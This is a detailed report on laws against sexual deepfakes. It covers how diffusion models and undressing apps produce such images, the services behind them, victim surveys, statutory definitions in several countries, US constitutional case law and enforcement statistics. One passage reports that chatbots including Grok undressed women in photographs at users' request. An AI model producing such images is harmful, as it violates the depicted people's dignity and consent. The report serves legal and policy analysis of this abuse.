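# Laws on Sexual Deepfakes as an Early Test of Regulating AI Outputs

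## How sexual deepfakes are made, and who has a hand in them

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic nude or sexual image or video of an identifiable person who did not consent to it. It is one kind of non-consensual intimate image, as are real photographs taken or shared without the subject's consent. If the person shown is a minor, most countries treat the image as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and ban it regardless of consent.

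Australia, France, Italy and the United States have laws aimed specifically at sexual deepfakes, as do most American states. Few other kinds of AI output have been banned by name so early or in so many places. The laws differ widely in whom they hold responsible, partly because a single image depends on many people and companies, most of whom never see it.

### How an image model produces a picture

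An image model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. In one widespread design, the diffusion model, developers add random noise to a vast collection of captioned pictures and have the program estimate the noise in each. After each attempt, they correct the weights slightly. Once its estimates are good, the program can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by a caption the user has typed, until a new picture remains.

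Editing works much the same way, but the program starts from an existing photograph. It keeps the parts the user wants to preserve and fills in the rest with what its training makes likely given the instruction. Photographers use this to remove a stranger from a holiday picture, but the same operation can replace clothing. The program has no information about the body underneath, so it invents one from patterns in its training pictures and keeps the real face, which identifies the victim.

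### From a Reddit forum to the chatbot, 2017–2025

Making a sexual deepfake took technical skill in 2017. By 2025, a person could make a sexualised picture of a real woman by typing one sentence to a chatbot.

The name "deepfake" and the first large community came from a Reddit forum, which Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, dates to 2 November 2017. Its members posted pornographic videos made by using software to map actresses' faces onto existing clips. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the software of those years as hard to run and inconsistent in its results. The forum had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it in February 2018. Many of them moved to a dedicated site, MrDeepFakes, which ran until May 2025.

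DeepNude, a program for Windows and Linux, removed most of the difficulty of making sexual deepfakes in 2019. The $50 program turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. After a press report brought a rush of buyers, the developers withdrew it, writing that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". They offered refunds and asked owners not to share it, but copies already sold still worked. Ding and colleagues note that the program could not produce nude men, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

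On 22 August 2022 the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose model that makes pictures from written descriptions. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from rivals such as OpenAI's DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone could download the weights, run them at home and retrain the model for their own purposes. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, a consumer graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory could make an image in a few seconds. Undressing apps, services built or marketed to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, multiplied in the same years and required only a photograph and a payment.

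The ability to undress people in photographs then spread to general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already had and nobody had marketed for that use. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress women in photographs when users asked it to in public replies on X. Reporters at WIRED found that people had also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis.

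### One image along the chain

Suppose a woman posts a portrait on a social network, and a man who knows her pays an undressing app to alter it. He deals only with the app, but Ding and colleagues, drawing on more than a hundred sources, identified 11 kinds of technology behind such transactions. These fall into five roles: creating the images, distributing them, helping people find the images or the tools, supplying infrastructure, and handling the money.

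The process starts with the training data, years before anyone makes a deepfake. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion mainly on a subset of LAION-5B, an open collection of captioned pictures from the web. One open dataset behind Stable Diffusion and similar models contained hundreds of child sexual abuse images, which academics discovered in late 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. A developer trains the base model on a dataset of this kind, then decides whether to keep the model on its own servers or let others copy it.

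If others can copy an image model, some will adapt it, by further training or with a small add-on file that specialises it in nudity or in one person's likeness. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined who supplies these parts, using 282,154 comments from the message board 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025. On 4chan, members shared 156 add-on files that between them targeted 141 famous women. On Reddit the traffic was mostly commercial, with links to 54 undressing apps. Some 4chan members also acted as teachers, writing guides and answering beginners' questions. The study links these teachers to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. That figure is an association, and some of those newcomers would presumably have managed without help, but it suggests that an account of how sexual deepfakes are made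 should include know-how as well as software.

The app wraps a model in a web page and relies on ordinary technology companies to run. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 undressing sites by the news outlet Indicator, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. The apps do not disclose which model they run, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced apps to their models. This matters legally because a victim who can identify the app may still be unable to identify the developer whose model made the picture.

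The man first has to find an undressing app, through an advertisement, a search engine, an app store or a referral link. Some sites have "gateway" pages, which set a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to such an app. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found 22 members of the European Parliament on these pages. The man then pays, by card or in cryptocurrency. If he shares the result, a platform or messaging service carries it. The woman's only part in this is having posted a portrait, and she may not hear of the image until other people have seen it.

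Action at each link reaches something different, and leaves something out of reach:

| Link in the chain | What action there can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | Some abilities of models not yet trained | Models already released |
| Base and adapted models | Requests that pass through the developer's own servers | Copies already downloaded |
| Apps and chatbots | Use by people without technical skill | Other apps that run the same model |
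| Developer platforms, hosting, domain and sign-in services | A whole site, or a public store of adapted models, at once | Operators who find another provider |
| Forums, search engines, advertising, app stores | Casual discovery | Users who already know where to go |
| Payment processors | Card income | Cryptocurrency payments and free tools |
| Distribution platforms | The spread of copies they find or receive reports of | The making of the image, and copies elsewhere |

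The closure of MrDeepFakes shows how much a sexual deepfake site can depend on a little-noticed service provider. The site had over 650,000 users and had survived years of campaigning against it. It shut down in May 2025 after a provider, which the site did not name, permanently withdrew its service and the site lost data as a result. As far as the public record shows, no law on sexual deepfakes required the provider to withdraw.

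### Who the victims are

Nicola Henry of Australia's RMIT University and fellow researchers surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. About 7% had experienced some form of AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The definition covered making, sharing or threatening to release an intimate image. An earlier survey, cited in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), put the share at 1.2%, but it asked only whether someone had created such an image, so the two figures alone do not measure growth.

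UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries were victims of sexual deepfakes within one year, including as many as one child in 25 in some of those countries. Interviewers questioned roughly 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, and the researchers scaled the answers to national populations.

In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men reported the abuse, against 3.8% of women, but women far outnumber men in counts of what is visible online. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men, or one in fourteen of the women and one in five hundred of the men. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) examined over 2,000 models adapted to depict particular people, and 96% depicted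 women.

The difference is more likely to come from the methods than from threats to release intimate images. Men report more than their share of such threats, but they also reported more abuse when the earlier survey asked only about creation. Surveys record what people know about and are willing to report, including images that never left a private chat, whereas web searches find what is public, which is largely about public figures. One weakness of the searches is that they count people "associated with" deepfake sites as well as people shown in an image. When Shultz and colleagues repeated the exercise for the European Parliament, they counted 46 women and four men but found live manipulated images of only eight members, all of them women. Women in the RMIT survey also reported worse effects than men did, including fear for their safety and harm to their health.

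### Forbidding an output or testing a system

A state that wants fewer of these images can regulate the output, or it can regulate the system before release. A law on outputs makes an image unlawful whatever software produced it and holds whoever is responsible liable, as libel law does with defamatory statements. Regulation before release requires a developer to test a model, and perhaps satisfy a regulator, before the public may use it, much as medicines must be licensed before anyone can buy them.

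Output rules are easier to write because the legislature has to describe the harm but need not predict which technology will cause it. They also leave alone developers whose models hurt nobody. But Shultz objects that the French, Australian, Italian and American laws apply only after an image exists and someone has found it, usually after it has already circulated. Testing before release could in principle prevent even the first image, but someone has to know in advance what to test for, and the requirement burdens every developer when only some release harmful models. Some newer laws fall between these approaches by banning the tools that make the images.

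Laws on sexual deepfakes are an early test of regulating AI outputs because there are many of them and some are old enough to have an enforcement record. It is also a fairly easy test, because hardly anyone defends the forbidden output and a person can usually recognise it on sight, which is not true of, say, dangerous technical advice.

Four parties can be liable for such an output:

- the person who makes or shares the image, who chose the victim and knows there was no consent;
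- the platform that hosts it, which usually learns of the image from a report;
- the business behind an undressing app, which built or marketed its product for this use;
- the developer of a general-purpose model, whose product can make the image among a great many lawful ones.

American legislatures have focused on individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states and found only five that explicitly address technology companies. The laws in California and New York cover the platforms and websites where images appear, while those in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas cover the technology that creates them. The four roles can also overlap. With Grok, xAI's model made the image, xAI's chatbot took the request, and the result appeared directly on X.

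Search engines, payment processors, app stores and hosting companies mostly fall outside this scheme, although the chain depends on them. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 American states wrote to the large search and payment companies, urging them to steer users away from the tools and refuse service to sellers. Shultz and colleagues want the European Union to go further and legally require app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

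## Which images the laws forbid

A legislature that bans an output has to define it precisely enough for a court to decide whether a particular picture is covered. Most laws on sexual deepfakes combine four elements: the image shows an identifiable person, its content is intimate, it looks real, and the person did not consent. Each element keeps something lawful outside the ban. For example, the identifiability requirement excludes AI pornography that shows nobody in particular, the realism requirement excludes cartoons, and the non-consent requirement excludes pictures that performers sell of themselves.

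### The wording of five laws

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" online. In England and Wales, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, as amended, covers sharing sexual deepfakes, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has made it an offence to create or request one since 6 February 2026. South Korea's sexual violence law has included an article on synthetic images since 2020. Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* covers transmitting such material. The EU's ban applies to AI systems and their use, while other laws cover the images themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

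| Law | Person shown | Intimate content | Realism | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "identifiable individual", by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple; sexual fluids; explicit conduct | "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" | No "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" |
| England and Wales | Another person whom the image appears to show | Sexual acts, using the toilet, exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts | "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film" | No consent, and no reasonable belief in it |
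| South Korea | Anyone whose recorded face, body or voice the maker alters | A form that may arouse sexual desire or shame | No test | Against the person's will |
| Australia | Another person whom the material "depicts, or appears to depict" | Sexual pose or activity, sexual organs, anal region, female breasts | No test, though a note mentions a "realistic but false depiction" | Sender knows there is none, or is reckless about it |
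| European Union | "identifiable natural person" | Intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | "realistic" | No "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" |

The laws set very different standards for consent. In England and Wales, general consent that covers the act is enough, and so is a reasonable but mistaken belief that the person consented. Under the European ban, the person must consent specifically to the image being generated. In Australia, a sender who never thought about whether the person consented counts as reckless.

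When the person depicted is an adult, the American offence has three further conditions. The person must not have voluntarily exposed, in a public or commercial setting, what the image shows. The image must not be a matter of public concern, and its publication must either cause harm or be meant to.

### Hard cases

Courts have ruled on few of the cases below, so most answers are interpretations of the laws' text. "Yes" means the law forbids the image if its other conditions are met.

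| Case | United States | England and Wales | South Korea | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person put in an ordinary bikini | No | Probably not | Possibly | Only in a sexual pose | No |
| Real person put in transparent clothing | Arguable | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Drawing | No | No | Probably not | Arguable | No |
| Realistic fake with a label | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
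| Victim's face on another body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of a consenting lookalike | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable | No |
| Realistic sexual satire of a politician | Not if of public concern | Yes, without a reasonable excuse | Yes | Yes, unless a reasonable person would accept it | Yes |
| Image made and never shown to anyone | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only outside personal use |
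| Consent to making, not to sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, sharing is outside the ban |

**Clothing.** Congress took its list of body parts from a 2022 civil statute, and the list begins with the word "uncovered". The American definition therefore doesn't cover a fake of a woman in a bikini, and lawyers could argue either way about a see-through dress. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* does cover the dress, since it expressly counts parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, as well as parts covered only by underwear. But it excludes whatever is "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", which probably includes ordinary swimwear. A fake of a woman in her underwear is thus an offence, while a fake of her in a bikini that covers as much probably is not. This gap became important when users began asking Grok for images of people in bikinis.

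Part of Australia's test is whether the person is in a "sexual pose", which doesn't require nudity. South Korea's test leaves the most room for interpretation. In 2020 its Supreme Court held that secretly filmed footage of a woman in leggings could meet a similar test in the article on hidden cameras.

**Drawings and labels.** Under the European Union's recitals, a depiction is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body credibly, even in an unreal setting. A convincing nude of a minister on the moon would count as realistic, but a cartoonish or physically impossible body would not. On this reading, labelling the image as fake would not change whether it counts.

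American law is less clear about labelled images. The Take It Down Act covers a deepfake only if a reasonable person would find it indistinguishable from an authentic image "when viewed as a whole", and a large caption reading "AI" is arguably part of the whole. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill on civil claims that the Senate passed in 2024, used the same definition but added that labels and context were irrelevant. The Take It Down Act has no such clause, which leaves the argument about captions open to a defendant.

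A face swap is an easy case everywhere because the face identifies the victim. The performer whose body the maker used may also be identifiable, for example by a birthmark, but US law probably doesn't protect her if she had exposed her body commercially.

It is harder to say whether the laws cover images of a lookalike. The English definition covers an image that appears to be a photograph of a person "but is not", which, read literally, could include a posed photograph of someone who looks like her. An accidental resemblance is not an offence, because the maker must intend to create an image of that person.

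**Satire.** Congress protected political speech by requiring prosecutors to prove that an image is not a matter of public concern. Australia exempts what a reasonable person would find acceptable, given the content, the circumstances and the effect on privacy. In England and Wales, the maker must prove a reasonable excuse, and ministers must review within two years how that defence is working. The European and South Korean texts contain no specific exception for satire, although the European one does not forbid caricature.

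The laws differ on images that are made but never shared. English law makes it an offence to create such an image or to ask for one, even if nobody makes it. South Korea originally punished only people who intended to distribute the image, but dropped that condition in October 2024. Australia's 2024 Act punishes sending an image, more severely if the sender also made it, but does not cover images that are never sent. The European ban applies even if nobody shares the image, but the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

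Under the Take It Down Act, consent to creating an image does not establish consent to publishing it. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state* tells officers that the English sharing offence likewise covers pictures taken with consent. England and the European Union exempt edits to an existing nude image that expose nothing new, such as changing the background.

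### Why the law on children has fewer elements

When the person shown is a child, the laws do not require proof that consent was missing, because a child cannot consent. The U.S. Congress's offence for deepfakes of minors also does not require prosecutors to prove harm or that the image was not a matter of public concern. They must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone's sexual desire. Congress left CSAM to older statutes, so this offence mainly adds images that fall short of it, such as some plain nudes.

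A law can also drop the requirements that an image be realistic and show an identifiable person. A 2003 federal statute bans obscene images of minors in any form, including drawings, even if the minor does not exist. Officers searching Eddie Seaton's computer found three anime images of boys with an adult woman, according to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025). In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction, which they said rested on a hand-drawn cartoon.

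The case for a broad ban is clear when an image shows a real child, because making it is often itself abuse and every copy prolongs that abuse. For images of imaginary children, governments have to rely on indirect harms, arguing that offenders use the pictures to groom children, that the pictures increase demand for real abuse, and that police waste time searching for victims who do not exist.

Laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) also cover some images of adults, because several of them go by the age a person appears to be. The English creation offence and the Australian offence both leave images of people who look like minors to CSAM law. In June 2026 a federal jury in Missouri convicted a man who had used an AI website to show female celebrities as abused children, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026).

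### What the First Amendment allows

American legislatures have less freedom than others to widen these definitions. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit retraced the main precedents in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which Law.co publishes in full. The argument runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words. A law that singles out pictures for what they show must usually pass strict scrutiny, meaning that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.
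2. Obscenity is an exception. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), though, a work is obscene only if it appeals to prurient interest, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. Mere nudity does not qualify. And under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), people may keep even obscene material at home.
3. Sexual images of real children are another exception, obscene or not, because producing them harms a child and circulation makes the harm worse. The Supreme Court held this in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it let states ban possession at home.
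4. If no real child was involved, the reason for that exception is missing.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct. The government had argued that such images help seduce children, but the Court replied that the state cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might come across it. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and later abuse. It also doubted that virtual images sustained the market for real ones, since few pornographers would risk prosecution if computer-generated images sold just as well. The government also argued that prosecutors would be unable to tell real images from fakes, and the Court answered that a state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

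Steven Anderegg's case applied that reasoning to AI-generated images. Prosecutors allege that he used Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic images of children who do not exist, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed. The alleged images were obscene, but Anderegg kept them at home, where *Stanley* applies, and the government had repeated arguments that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002. The other three charges remain.

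Two of the three judges expressed misgivings about this result in a separate opinion and asked the Supreme Court for guidance, now that synthetic images are nearly indistinguishable from real ones. They also made an argument that the government had not, that demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones because training data has included images of real abuse. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, agreed in November that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

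None of this protects deepfakes of real children. The Court in *Ashcroft* did not rule on altered pictures of real children, which it said "implicate the interests of real children", and appeals courts have since upheld convictions for them. For example, in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that the Constitution does not protect images that combined children's faces with adult bodies.

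### Does privacy justify a ban on fakes?

State courts have upheld laws on real intimate photographs of adults mainly as protections of privacy. In *People v. Austin* (2019), a woman had sent relatives and friends nude pictures of her former fiancé's lover. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny, reasoning that the law regulated the disclosure of private information much as laws on medical records do.

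The defendant in *State v. Casillas* (2020) used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video, which was then sent to 44 people. Minnesota's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the law, citing the severe harm to victims and the law's narrow terms, including its requirement of a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Reasoning based on privacy does not apply neatly to deepfakes, because an undressing app invents a body rather than revealing something true that its subject had kept private. The Take It Down Act reflects this difference. For authentic images of adults, prosecutors must show that the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For forgeries, they must instead show that the victim did not consent. Australia's 2024 Act likewise repealed a definition of "private sexual material" that had depended on an expectation of privacy.

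The difference also affects whether victims can sue. According to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General, it is unsettled whether the federal civil claim created in 2022 covers forgeries. Because Congress created separate offences for real images and forgeries, courts could infer that it meant the older claim to cover only real images. But Congress also defined a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the 2022 statute.

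The harm of appearing in sexual images against one's will could replace privacy as the justification, since a victim can suffer it even when every viewer knows that the image is fake. *Casillas* therefore extends to fakes more easily than *Austin*. The harms that the Minnesota court relied on in *Casillas*, such as distress and damage to a career, do not depend on the picture being genuine. Falsehood, the basis of libel, is a weaker candidate because it would leave out fakes that nobody believes. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a preacher because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.

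A ban on publishing realistic fakes, with conditions like those in the federal offence, therefore has a good chance of surviving strict scrutiny. England's offence of making an image, even if it is kept private, would be much harder to defend in an American court. The victim may never learn of the image, and *Stanley* protects even obscene material at home. A state could reply that private files leak, but in *Ashcroft* the Court refused to let governments ban speech because it might lead to a crime "at some indefinite future time". The state would do better to argue that making the image itself injures the victim.

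## Punishing the people who make and share them

Legislatures first criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes, where the harm is easiest to see, and have since extended the law to earlier steps, closer to the point when someone first asks for an image. Countries differ widely in how early their offences apply and in how police have used them.

### From asking for an image to sharing it

Suppose a man pays a stranger on Telegram, a messaging app, to turn a female colleague's portrait into a nude. The stranger makes the image, and the man keeps it on his phone, looks at it, threatens to send it to her parents and then does. A South Korean prosecutor could bring a charge over almost every step, while an American federal prosecutor could not bring one until the man made the threat.

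Unless marked otherwise, the prison terms below are the maximums under each country's main statute on sexual deepfakes when the person shown is an adult.

| Act | United States (federal) | England and Wales | Australia (federal) | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 2 years | 6 months; 2 years if done to distress or humiliate, or for sexual gratification | 6 years; 7 if the sender also made the image | 7 years |
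| Threatening to share | 18 months | 2 years | No specific offence | Minimum of 1 year |
| Making | No offence | 6 months | No offence unless shared | 7 years |
| Asking someone to make | No offence | 6 months | No offence | No separate offence, but buyers face 3 years |
| Possessing | No offence | No offence | No offence | 3 years |
| Viewing | No offence | No offence | No offence | 3 years |

American states acted before Congress did. Virginia banned the sharing of real intimate photographs in 2014 and in 2019 became one of the first states to add deepfakes, according to a review for a research foundation in South Korea's Gyeonggi province (백 and 박, 2025, *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*). In 2023 Texas made it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake of an adult, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. By 2026 Ding and colleagues' collection of state laws covered 44 states. More than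 20 states also make it a felony to possess a sexual deepfake of a child, and a few punish viewing one.

Congress followed in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act. Its maximum prison sentence for publishing a sexual deepfake rises to three years if the person shown is a minor.

England and Wales introduced these offences in stages. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, Jones's study for the domestic-abuse charity Refuge, starts the history in 2015, when Parliament made it a crime to disclose private sexual photographs with intent to cause distress. Threatening to disclose them became a crime in 2021. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a basic sharing offence that does not require intent to cause distress, and it expressly covered digitally altered images. Making or requesting a sexual deepfake became an offence in February 2026.

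South Korea has gone furthest. Its 2020 deepfake offence carried up to five years in prison. In August 2024 the country learned of Telegram rooms where members traded deepfakes of people they knew, and by October parliament had raised the maximum to seven years and made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch such material. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors can instead use the CSAM law, which sets minimum terms of five years for making the material and one year for buying, possessing or viewing it.

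The case for punishing possession and viewing is that even people who only watch give the makers an audience, and often an income. 백 and 박 summarise Jo Hye-min's study of 152 Korean judgments, in which 22.6% of the cases involved someone commissioning an image through social media or Telegram. The legal scholar Jeong Gyeong-hwan, however, has argued that the amended Korean law is too vague about what counts as a forbidden composite and about how much each participant must have known. A viewer's guilt is also harder to establish than a maker's.

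The outcome also depends heavily on which charge prosecutors choose. A court in Cheonan acquitted a man charged with possessing CSAM after he paid 20,000 won (about $13) for pictures that put the faces of underage celebrities on other women's nude bodies, the business daily 헤럴드경제 reported.

### What South Korean police and courts have done

South Korea publishes the fullest enforcement figures. Its police run year-long crackdowns on online sexual abuse, a category that includes deepfakes, secretly filmed footage and CSAM. *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) gives the latest results, and The Korea Herald gives most of the previous year's figures. News reports in English often say that all the suspects were "arrested", but the Korean term covers any suspect the police identify and book, and most of these suspects stay out of custody.

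| | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 – Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of online sexual abuse | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| Cases solved | 3,411 | 3,267 |
| Suspects booked | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| Suspects held in custody | 221 | 148 |
| Deepfake cases | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| Teenagers among deepfake suspects | about 62% | 59.5% |

The percentages for teenagers come from Asia News Network's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) and 성's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박* (2026).

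Police solve most of the cases they record. For deepfakes alone, Financial News (2026) reported that police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 offences recorded in the earlier year, or 80%, and booked 1,438 people. The 1,827 figure is higher than the 1,553 in the table because it also counts deepfakes of minors that police handled as CSAM.

Deepfake cases fell by about 26%, from 1,603 in the first ten months of 2025 to 1,176 in the same months of 2026. The police credit heavier penalties and a government-wide response. Their counts aren't fully consistent, since the figure for these ten months is slightly higher than the one for the whole crackdown, which started six weeks earlier.

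In the latest crackdown, police also pursued customers. They caught a man in his twenties who had advertised on social media since 2023 that he would turn photographs of people's acquaintances into sexual videos. They then booked 112 of his customers, all men, who had sent him pictures and bought the results.

Korean courts were lenient at first. Of 87 people tried for deepfake offences between June 2020 and June 2024, 24 went to prison, 34 received suspended prison terms and 14 paid fines. Judges tended to reduce sentences for first offenders and those who expressed remorse, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. In the judgments that Jo studied, 42.8% of offenders went to prison. The two sets of cases probably overlap, so the higher share is only weak evidence that judges have become stricter.

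The heaviest sentences have gone to offenders with many victims. A Seoul court sentenced the main offender in one case to ten years for crimes against dozens of victims, including graduates of Seoul National University, according to The Korea Times' *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years* (2024). Victims with wealthy backers may also fare better. Kang (2026) reported in *SM Entertainment Says 12 Deepfake Offenders Got Prison Terms* that the music company had announced prison sentences for 12 people for offences against its singers.

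### Working out an enforcement rate

An enforcement rate is the share of offences that reach a given outcome, such as a charge or a conviction:

enforcement rate = offences that reach the outcome ÷ offences committed

Nobody can count all the offences, because many victims never learn of the image and others tell no one. Published rates therefore use reported offences as the denominator. The Korean figures in 백 and 박 allow a rough calculation for the years before the 2024 scandal. Police received 156 reports of sexual deepfakes in 2021, 160 in 2022 and 180 in 2023, a total of 496.

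| Stage | Number | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to police, 2021–2023 | 496 | 100% |
| People tried, June 2020 – June 2024 | 87 | 18% |
| Found guilty | 74 | 15% |
| Sent to prison | 24 | 5% |

Of the 74 people, two were found guilty but not sentenced, and the rest received prison terms, suspended terms or fines. Two others were acquitted, and the published breakdown does not account for another 11.

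So roughly one report in seven led to a conviction and one in twenty to prison. These ratios are crude because they compare people with reports, when one man may account for dozens of reports, and because the trials span a slightly longer period than the reports. They also omit teenagers whose cases went to juvenile courts, which makes the justice system look less active than it was. Police crime statistics list 597 offences for the same three years, and using that figure instead would lower the conviction rate to 12%.

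Many cases ended long before trial. In 2023 police suspended 38.2% of their deepfake investigations, against 10.9% for digital sex crimes as a whole.

The larger problem is that the conviction rate omits cases never reported to police. In 2024 the national support centre helped 1,807 victims of sexual deepfakes, while police received 964 reports. If the same gap had existed in the earlier years, the conviction rate would fall from 15% to about 8%, and that still leaves out victims who neither sought help nor knew there was anything to report. Nearly all offenders can therefore go unpunished even when the conviction rate among reported cases is high, and a law that encourages more victims to come forward can make the rate look worse.

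### England, the United States and Australia

Few reports of intimate image offences in England and Wales lead to a charge. Refuge asked all 43 police forces for their records and received usable data on outcomes from 25. Between July 2021 and February 2026, these forces recorded 21,905 intimate image offences, of which 1,047, or 4.8%, ended in a charge or summons. The figures cover real photographs as well as deepfakes, and mostly date from before making a sexual deepfake became an offence.

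New offences did not improve the charge rate. Recorded cases rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, but the number of people charged barely changed, from 236 to 233. The rate also varied widely between forces, from 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys to 10.4% in Cheshire. Dyfed-Powys recorded only 112 cases, but the rate was also low in Greater Manchester, at 3.6% of 2,917 cases. Since all the forces apply the same law, the differences probably have more to do with how they investigate and record cases.

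The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, when James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, he had harassed former partners and other women with calls, messages and posts, and had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he made more than 700 images to post on a website for child sexual abuse material. Court Watch reported that some of the images showed one of the women and her mother in sexual conduct with minors.

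A judge later sentenced Strahler to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Little of that can be due to the new law, under which publishing a forgery carries two or three years. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which were federal crimes before 2025 and carry much longer terms. The case shows that prosecutors will use the Act, but a better test would be a case against someone whose only offence was publishing a deepfake of an adult. The U.S. Department of Justice has also used the Act to seize the domain names of a deepfake site.

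Australia's best-known case was a civil one. Anthony Rotondo posted 12 deepfakes of six Australian women between late 2022 and October 2023, before the country had a criminal offence aimed at such images, according to Information Age. The online safety regulator, eSafety, sued him under the Online Safety Act. He admitted posting the images on MrDeepFakes, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500 plus costs (eSafety, *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*). That is about A$28,600 per image, though he had also initially refused to obey notices to remove them.

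A civil penalty has practical advantages. The regulator brings the case, so the victims do not have to, and it need only prove its claims on the balance of probabilities. But this case took almost two years from filing to judgment, and a fine has little effect on a defendant who has no money or is beyond the court's reach. Companies can also sue offenders, as xAI has done with some of its users.

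### Can the law reach the people responsible?

Refuge's data suggest that offenders' anonymity, which critics often raise, ends fewer reported cases than one might expect. Police had identified a suspect in at least 13,312 of the 21,905 cases (61%), but brought no charge in 12,265 of those. In 6,848 of the cases without a charge, the victim withdrew or could not support the investigation further. In the other 5,417, the victim was willing to support it but police judged the evidence inadequate.

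Police could have obtained some of that evidence. Jones describes officers who were slow to seize suspects' phones, who took the victim's phone instead, or who returned a suspect's device with the images still on it. Some officers blamed victims for sharing pictures. The account comes from Refuge's caseworkers, who see the cases that go badly, but it fits the figures.

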